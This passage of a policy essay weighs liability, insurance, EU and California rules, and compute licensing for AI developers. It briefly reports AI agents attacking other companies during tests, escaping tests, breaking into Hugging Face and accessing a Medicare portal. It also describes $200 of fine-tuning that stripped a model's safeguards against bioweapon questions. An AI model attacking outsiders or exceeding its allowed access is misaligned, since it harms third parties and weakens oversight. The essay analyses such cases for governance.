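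In October 2026, an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, made a related argument about AI companies preparing to sell shares. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The article argues that this privilege is justified only where insurance, regulation or compensation covers the damage a company does to other people. Because money can't make up for a catastrophe, the article proposes that Congress require licences and independent tests, along with insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. It also suggests making executives personally liable if they override safety findings, and barring the company and its insurer from paying on their behalf.

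Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that existing legal doctrine is "ill-equipped" for highly capable systems and call for oversight during research and development. They begin with an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, and the modified model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues put the cost of training the original at $5 million, and they accept that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment still shows that the party most able to pay damages may not be the one most at fault. Meta could pay large damages and had added safeguards, but someone with little money could take the last and most dangerous step of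 removing them.

Authorities can partly address the problem of irreversible harm by punishing breaches of safety rules before they lead to disaster, much as police fine drivers for speeding when nobody has been hurt. A company that might escape one enormous claim through bankruptcy can still pay a fine for careless testing. This approach requires rules that define careless testing and officials who find out when it happens.

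### The European Union's first questions

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, many of which could not pay it.

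The Commission's AI Office used its powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Each request must warn the company that it may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

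Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's questions. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's AI law, so the Commission can put the same questions to developers who publish their weights. Its threat to close the European market should worry a company with European customers, but less so one that gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere.

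cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies that the Commission had questioned. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, this time about how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents had affected Europe. That was 108 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

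Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the second round to journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, p may be fairly low even for the best-known developers, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a regulator that relies on reports won't learn of it either.

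Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step, with formal investigations possible later. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Four months is too short to judge a new regulator, but the early record shows that the AI Office could reach dozens of companies quickly and then depended on what they told it.

### Penalties in the United States

California's SB 53 has much smaller penalties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a large developer's failure to report a critical incident or follow its own published safety framework. A company that considered only this penalty would never spend $2 million to prevent a single violation, even if it knew that the precaution would work and that the state would detect the violation. The law may still have some effect, because a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules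 would embarrass it with customers, and a victim's lawyer could use the finding as evidence of negligence.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that several American states had opened their own inquiries.

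All these authorities need to learn of an incident while the evidence still exists. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI also did not immediately disclose that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal. Until the source of an attack is disclosed, a victim who can't identify it has nobody to sue, and whoever ran the agents may routinely delete the logs.

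### Websites that make fake nude images

The cases so far concern a few rich companies, but San Francisco has tried enforcement against a scattered group of small ones. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nude images. The sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The named defendants included companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and the complaint allowed for 50 more defendants that the city had not yet identified.

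By June 2025, according to the city attorney's office, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop. This is a better result than the deterrence formula would suggest. The payment was small relative to the number of visits, but a court order to close a site, unlike a fine, doesn't depend on the defendant's assets.

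This result also came from suing websites. A commercial site has to attract customers and take payments, so it can be traced, and a judge can order it to shut down even if its owner never appears in court. Someone who runs a downloaded image model on a home computer needs neither customers nor a website. The suit also took ten months to reach its first settlement, and anyone with the same software can open another site under a new name.

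The European Union has since targeted both the makers of these apps and the services that carry them. A ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For small companies, the AI Act caps the fine at the lower of the two figures, so a site with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. Those four services belong to three very rich companies that are easy to find, whereas the makers of the apps may be poor and hard to find.

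### Scherer's statute

Scherer proposes a voluntary certification system that uses liability to regulate AI companies. To get a certificate, a developer would give its source code and test results to an agency, which would run its own tests but could not ban uncertified systems. Someone injured by a certified system could win damages only by proving negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If every company responsible was insolvent, a public fund would cover any damages they could not pay.

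Companies would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, for harm caused by uncertified systems offered commercially. A victim could therefore recover the full amount from any one company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That company could then sue the others for their shares.

Suppose a start-up with $5 million builds an uncertified medical chatbot, a software dealer sells it to a hospital group worth $10 billion, and the chatbot causes $100 million of harm. The patients can recover everything from the hospital group. The group can try to recover some of it from the dealer and from the start-up, which goes bankrupt after paying at most $5 million. A hospital group that foresaw this would insist on a certified product or examine the chatbot carefully. The start-up's incentives to prevent harm are as weak as before, but it can no longer sell the chatbot without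 satisfying someone who has a lot to lose.

Joint liability can reach a solvent distributor, if there is one, when the builder has no assets. Shavell makes the same recommendation in general terms, but notes that extending liability to a second party reduces risk to the degree that this party has assets and can control what the first one does. A hospital can exert control by refusing to buy a product, and an app store can do so by refusing to list an app. The operator of a site that hosts enormous numbers of free models knows much less about what each one might do. If the operator were liable for harm from all of them, it might well remove every small developer's work, including harmless models.

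Sometimes there is no distributor, as when an attacker downloads free weights, modifies them and uses them against a victim. Scherer aimed the strict rule at programs offered for commercial sale or use, so it may not cover a model that somebody gives away.

The treatment of modified systems is another weakness. Scherer expected companies to dispute whether the product that caused the harm was still the one the agency had certified. Before the trial, a judge would decide this and identify where the system departed from the certified version. Everyone before that point would keep the lighter liability, and everyone after it would face strict liability. A certified developer would also lose its protection if it sold the system to dealers without a contract forbidding them to modify it.

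Suppose Meta's original model had been certified and a criminal had done the fine-tuning in the MIT experiment. Strict liability would fall first on the criminal, who probably has no money. The victims could recover from Meta only by proving that it was negligent, perhaps because it had published weights whose safeguards anyone could remove for $200. The public fund would not help them, because it covers certified systems and the fine-tuned model would no longer be certified. The scheme thus gives the least help to the victims of the people who are hardest to deter. Congress could extend the fund to uncertified systems, but then careful developers or taxpayers would pay for the careless developers.

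Scherer would also exempt tests before certification from strict liability, as long as developers ran them in a closed environment. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers, for instance. This looks sensible after the summer of 2026, because a company whose agents escaped from a test would lose the exemption just when those agents could start to hurt outsiders.

### Compulsory insurance

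Another way to find someone who can pay for the harm is to require developers to buy insurance. Few companies with too little money to pay for the harm they might cause will buy it voluntarily. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Compulsory insurance solves that problem but may weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it will charge careful ones less. In the earlier example, the precaution lowers the insurer's expected payments on a $1 billion policy by $5 million, so a developer that gets this back through a lower premium will spend $2 million on the precaution. If the insurer can't see the precaution, the premium stays the same, and the developer has no reason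 to take it. Insurance would then make matters worse, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. Shavell imagines that a utility worth $200 million, required to carry $1 billion of cover, might cut back on safety inspections it would have paid for if its own money were at stake.

An AI model is much harder for an insurer to check than a sprinkler system, for the same reasons it is hard for a regulator to check, and the developer may change the model the week after the policy starts. Insurers also prefer accidents that happen independently, so that premiums from customers who don't have one help pay the claims of those who do. If thousands of customers build on one model and it has a flaw, they may all claim at once.

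The requirement would also shut out some developers. With a 3% chance of an accident and a 50% chance of a claim afterwards, full cover in the example costs $15 million a year before the insurer adds its expenses. The company with $5 million can't pay that. Excluding it may be good if it really would create $30 million of expected harm, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people who ought to take part. A minimum asset requirement is cruder still. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000, because accidents are rare. Its owner might be able to pay $100,000 but not meet a requirement to own $2 million.

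Car insurance is compulsory in most American states, and the requirement works partly because police can stop a driver and ask for proof of insurance. Nobody can make the same check on a person running an AI model at home. Compulsory insurance would therefore suit mid-sized companies that sell AI products openly. They are easy to find, can afford a premium, and may be too small to pay for the harm themselves.

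### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Scherer's scheme and the European rules both combine action before and after release, so the usual distinction between approval and liability doesn't describe them very well. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) draw a better distinction, between the stage of development a rule covers and when somebody checks whether the developer obeyed it.

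The main example is a bank that trains a program to decide who gets a loan. A rule can cover the training, for example by forbidding the bank to use certain data. It can also cover the finished program before the bank uses it, or the results, such as how many borrowers fail to repay.

| What the rule covers | Check before the bank uses the program | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Officials inspect the data that the bank plans to use | Officials inspect the bank's records after a complaint |
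| The finished program | Officials run it on an imaginary recession | Officials run a saved copy after many loans have gone bad |
| Results | Not possible | Officials count the loans that went bad |

Rules about training are rigid because legislators write them before anyone knows what the data will show. Regulators can judge results instead, but this is blunt because it partly punishes or rewards luck. Many of a sensible lending program's loans may go bad because a factory closed, while a reckless program may look good in a boom. Gillis and colleagues think a rule about the finished program avoids both faults. They point out that this option doesn't exist for human loan officers, because nobody can write down and test their future decisions.

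Checking later is useful when there are many developers. The law could require every developer to meet a standard for the finished model and to keep a copy of the model with its test results. Officials would examine these records only after an accident. This would cost far less than approving every model, and it would give a court better evidence of negligence than the accident alone. However, this approach still relies on the threat of punishment, so the usual limits on p and A apply. Someone who ignores the standard will probably not keep the copy either.

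Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that examining a complex program may cost more than counting results, so a regulator with little money might prefer to count results. Their scheme also works only if the program is finished at some point, which is true of a loan program but may not be true of an agent that writes its own tools. Investigators may learn little about what such an agent did in June from a copy its developer saved in March. Regular copies and a log of the agent's actions would help, but someone would have to store and read them.

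### How developers get round fixed rules

A company can design around any rule precise enough for officials to check easily. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly based on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections that met the limit. Nvidia broke no law, and Chinese developers could buy chips that the rule was meant to keep from them until the government rewrote it a year later.

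Developers can respond to a compute threshold in the same way. A developer that wanted to avoid the European duties could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or use better training methods to reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro seems to fall just below the threshold, though this may be a coincidence. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company might be tempted to move its AI work into a small subsidiary. Legislators anticipated this and counted the revenue of affiliates as well. In liability cases, courts can sometimes make a parent company pay what a subsidiary owes if the parent left it without assets.

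Gaming the rules matters more in AI than in most fields because AI changes faster than the law. Rewriting a regulation normally takes about a year, and several generations of models can appear in that time. Developers may also use AI to search laws for loopholes, which until recently required expensive lawyers. Governments can do the same before they pass a law, if they are quick to adopt AI.

Broad standards are harder to get round than fixed rules. A company can't aim just below "reasonable care", because it won't know exactly where the line is until a judge decides. The same vagueness makes it hard for honest developers to know in advance what they have to do, and it favours companies that can afford to argue in court. Most legal systems therefore use fixed rules for common situations and a broad standard for unexpected ones. A law on AI could treat compliance with a checklist as evidence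 of care without making it a complete defence. A company that met every item but ignored an obvious danger could then still lose in court. The broad standard would give the developer with $5 million no more reason to worry than the checklist would.

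## Licensing computing power

Fines and lawsuits do little to deter developers who have no money or cannot be found. But every developer needs computers, and training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Compute licensing would require people to get permission, or at least register, before owning a large cluster of chips or starting a large training run. A licensing authority could then find developers by looking for their machines.

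### Why compute is easier to control than code or data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for licensing computing power. Several of its 19 contributors worked at OpenAI, which would be one of the first companies to need a licence. The paper compares compute with the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds four properties that make compute easier to govern.

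Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity. Microsoft's data centre in Iowa, of the type that trained GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. By one estimate, there were about 140 data centres of that size worldwide in 2023.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and nobody can take the copies back. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

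An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how fast each type works. Talent has no comparable measure; citation counts, for example, favour older scientists.

Finally, computing power depends on a few suppliers. TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so a government that wanted to know where new chips went would have few companies to ask.

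Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgement, but the basic contrast between a physical object and a file is hard to dispute.

An authority should care about training even though most safety law is about how people use a product. A single copy of a finished model can run on fairly little hardware, so officials would struggle to find every copy, and a thief who stole the weights would not report having them. Harm can also spread far beyond the place where someone uses a model. If a model designs a dangerous virus for one customer, that customer can send the design to anyone.

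Compute also suits licensing because developers can estimate how much they will use before training a model. A limit on a model's abilities would address the danger more directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, since a small specialised model may be dangerous in one field and a huge general one may be harmless. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend controls only on industrial quantities of compute, and only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm. They also warn that monitoring could expose private data or trade secrets, and that whoever controls access to chips could abuse that power.

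### How a licensing regime would work

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much better than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, and sets out the five steps that any full licensing regime would need.

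Under the draft treaty, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Developers would need permission to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The treaty would separately limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because many of them can't be recalled and people could otherwise keep improving them.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even a broken chip would stay registered until an official certified its destruction.

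The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. The time a training run takes is:

training compute / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24 and twenty years to reach 10^25. Real training runs are slower because chips spend some time waiting for data. An owner with one unregistered cluster would therefore need a long time to break the ban. The calculation assumes that nobody joins several clusters together.

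A developer who wanted to use a registered cluster for a run above 10^22 FLOP would first have to submit a declaration containing the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

Checks would continue during training. The treaty's technical staff could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. To find undeclared clusters, governments would combine inspections with intelligence, records of chip sales, electricity data and whistleblower reports.

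In the last step, each country would enforce the limits on its own residents. If a country broke the limits or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project by unspecified means.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Their main precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. That record would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. A less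 pessimistic government could accept some evasion and would probably choose a higher threshold, so that its licences covered only the dozen or so largest developers.

### What current laws require

The European Union and California already have compute thresholds, but neither makes a developer wait for permission to train or release a model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model and that one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that this duty can begin during planning, because a company must reserve chips for a large run well in advance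 and so knows roughly how much compute it will use.

A model above the European threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, but its developer can contest that presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. It could do this with a model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates is just below the threshold.

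California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. According to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that passes the threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish information about each new model. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach".

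The following table applies the three sets of rules to training runs of different sizes.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Usually none | None | None |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Documentation and a summary of training data | None | Permission needed |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Documentation and a summary of training data | None | Forbidden |
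| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Also notification, risk assessment and incident reports | None | Forbidden |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Also notification, risk assessment and incident reports | Published safety information and incident reports | Forbidden |

The draft treaty allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but it would have banned training most of the models that Western governments now worry about, including Chinese open-weight models that neither existing threshold covers. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

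Under President Biden's executive order, since revoked, developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The lower threshold for biology partly answers the objection that small specialised models fall below compute thresholds. The order's threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. Almost nobody owned a cluster that large, but a university department or a start-up might well own more than 16 chips.

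All these rules depend on developers to report their compute honestly. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used or whether it declared every run.

### Checking compliance in the hardware

Policy papers often assume that chips could report on their owners or work only with a licence. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed these proposals and sorted 20 methods by how ready they are.

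| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, visits by inspectors |
| Needs engineering work | A chip register, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments sign with cryptographic keys |

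Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. These records can reveal a large training run without anyone reading the customer's code. They don't cover developers that own their chips, and no single company can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

Power use can reveal a large data centre, and infrared images may show its heat. But high power use doesn't show that the centre is training AI, because a weather simulation also uses a lot of power for days. In tests on cooperative systems, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But if 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software were wrong about 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically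 tested the software against people trying to fool it.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could show that a chip had left the country where its owner registered it, but not what the chip was being used for.

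Checking a training threshold directly would require chips to count their own operations. In one design, each chip has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless the authority renews it. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Existing chips have counters for finding faults, but their makers did not design them to prevent owners from changing the counts.

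Another method would check how a model was trained. During training, the developer would regularly save the weights and record which data it was using. An inspector could later pick one saved version, repeat the training from there and see whether it produced the next. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole run. To protect trade secrets, the developer and inspector might do this on a computer they both trusted. Researchers have described such protocols but have not yet produced one that is both efficient and provably secure.

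Off-switches in chips would enforce a licence as well as check it. In one scheme, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one, because any government that depended on such chips would worry that they could be disabled from abroad, especially since the United States dominates chip design. Several governments could share control of the switch, but so far this is only a concept.

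The methods that work today mostly suit a government dealing with companies that cooperate. Treaty partners who distrust each other would want metered chips and proof of training, which need the most work. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, so a rule that bound TSMC and Nvidia would cover less of the world's supply.

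No chip will be completely secure against an owner who can take it apart. Ansari argues that it would be enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and to ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach when it inspects nuclear sites, using seals and cameras that are meant to reveal interference but could not stop an army.

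Inspectors can already visit data centres, and Scher and colleagues would rely on these visits at first, so their treaty depends less on future chips than it might seem. But visits take a lot of staff, and inspectors still need a way to tell whether the machines are training a new model or running an existing one.

### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls g-fold every year. If it takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it will take:

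10^26 / g^t

Setting this equal to 10^25 and solving for t gives the time until a tenth of the compute is enough:

t = log 10 / log g

| Yearly improvement (g) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study of past language models by Ho and colleagues. Rahman uses the same study, so the two papers are not independent evidence for that rate. The slowest rate is calculated from figures Narayanan and Kapoor cited for image classifiers, which show a 44-fold improvement in seven years. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are illustrations of faster progress.

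Progress can also jump ahead of the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years' progress at the average rate. A regulator that had planned for a steady decline would not have been prepared for that drop.

The evidence from recent models is even less certain. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 less than six months later, with one-eleventh of the compute. Taken at face value, that is more than a hundredfold improvement a year. But the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed. One pair of models can't establish a trend, though this one suggests that an authority shouldn't treat threefold as an upper limit.

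The cluster limit becomes outdated as fast as the training threshold. If 16 H100s are the most that people can safely own without registering today, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the safe number falls to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues point out that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

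This seems to be a reason to lower thresholds over time, but many experts recommend raising them. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The disagreement comes from different purposes for the rule. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as their budgets grow, and the compute in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

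Starting from 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that tracked the leading developers would rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. One that tracked a fixed ability would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24, assuming the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year. The two thresholds would be almost 150-fold apart, so no single number could serve both purposes. A threshold for the leaders would be much easier to run because it would always cover only a few developers. It would give the government early notice of a new ability, but it would not prevent others from gaining that ability for long.

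Procedures for revising the thresholds differ. The European Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature does not have to follow the advice. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

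Distillation, like greater efficiency, can put a capable model below a threshold. A developer could keep a large model private and sell only a smaller one distilled from it. The Commission has partly dealt with this by also counting the larger model's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes general AI more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumed that such restrictions would slow efficiency gains to 50% a year instead of stopping them. At that rate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold.

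The ban on research would also extend the regime from regulating equipment to regulating ideas. In the United States, an order not to publish an algorithm would face the strongest form of the First Amendment objection to prior restraint. Many people who would accept licences for clusters would oppose the ban. Without it, however, a compute threshold can only delay the spread of a capability.

### Compute spent after training

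Training thresholds also leave out inference, which is the running of a finished model. A model can often do better if it spends more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at greater length or by making several attempts and keeping the best one. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving a programming problem, and that a test can tell whether the solution works. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

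1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The model's training compute does not change. The gain would be smaller if the model kept making the same mistake, and there would be little gain if nobody could recognise a correct answer.

Developers can replace some training with more inference. A company could train a model below the threshold and let customers pay for longer reasoning. That model might then match a larger one that needed a licence. The threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do, since that depends partly on how much each user spends. Ansari finds no comprehensive proposal for governing inference and expects the need for one to become more urgent.

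The boundary between training and ordinary use is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer's program uses the successful ones to adjust the weights. Much of this work resembles ordinary use. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so the legal position there is fairly clear, but an inspector may find it harder to recognise training from the activity of the chips.

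Registering computing clusters works better than setting a training threshold when AI development is dispersed. Running a model for millions of users, or for thousands of agents at once, still takes many chips, and a register would show who had them. It would not reveal an attacker who needed only a few good answers from a model. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute will be less effective against small-scale use, particularly when anyone can download the weights.

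Scher and colleagues use the same point to argue for acting early. Before anyone trains a dangerous model, an authority only has to watch training. Once such a model exists, the authority has to watch everyone who might run it, which would be far more intrusive.

### Training in many places at once

The case for licensing assumes that large training runs take place in large, visible clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe two ways this is changing and complain that people often confuse the two.

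In distributed training, one organisation uses several data centres that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. The main reason is that a company that can't get enough electricity in one place may be able to get it across several. The largest training runs already need well over 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 households, and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

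In decentralised training, many people or firms contribute their own chips, and no central organisation coordinates the work. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research are trying to build models that their contributors own collectively. None had achieved full decentralisation by mid-2025, but six of the field's best-known companies had raised a total of about $145 million.

Both rely on the same technical advance. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. They used to do this so often that the chips needed extremely fast connections. Newer methods reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500, so in some cases ordinary internet connections may be enough.

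When a company like Google spreads a training run across its own data centres, the run is hardly any harder to detect, since each centre is enormous and its owner is well known. A licensing authority would need to add up the compute across sites, which a register of clusters would help it do. It could stop the run with one order to the company.

Decentralised training is harder to detect because each site may be small, and harder to stop because nobody is in charge. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants check one another's work and can carry on if some of them leave. Kryś and colleagues note that developers of these networks see the lack of an off-switch as a problem but have no clear solution. Scherer described scattered and unconnected people contributing to software libraries, and in these networks such people would train a model together.

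A dishonest company could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them saw how large it was. Ansari compares this "compute structuring" to splitting payments to evade rules against money laundering. Kryś and colleagues expect it to be hard to detect unless the providers share information, but they are unsure how many companies would try it.

So far, the public results are well behind the leading models. In 2024 start-ups trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these did worse on tests than conventionally trained models of similar size. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman lists, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than 1/200 of the compute used for xAI's Grok-3, but nearly half the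 amount that the draft treaty would forbid.

Kryś and colleagues doubt that volunteers will overtake the large companies. Better communication doesn't reduce the number of calculations training requires, and a company with a million chips can adopt any useful technique a start-up invents. They also see benefits in decentralisation, which could weaken the hold of a few companies over AI and let hospitals, for instance, help train a model without handing over their records.

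A well-funded developer might evade licensing deliberately. Rahman finds that it could spread training runs above current thresholds over unregistered hardware, at a cost that rises steeply near the frontier. This finding comes from a simulation based on much smaller experiments, so the costs are uncertain, particularly for the largest runs. Rahman thinks chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections could together restore oversight. The rising cost should help them, because a project trying to match the leading models would need many chips, suppliers and staff, and any supplier or employee might report it.

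## Control through chip makers, cloud providers and hosting platforms

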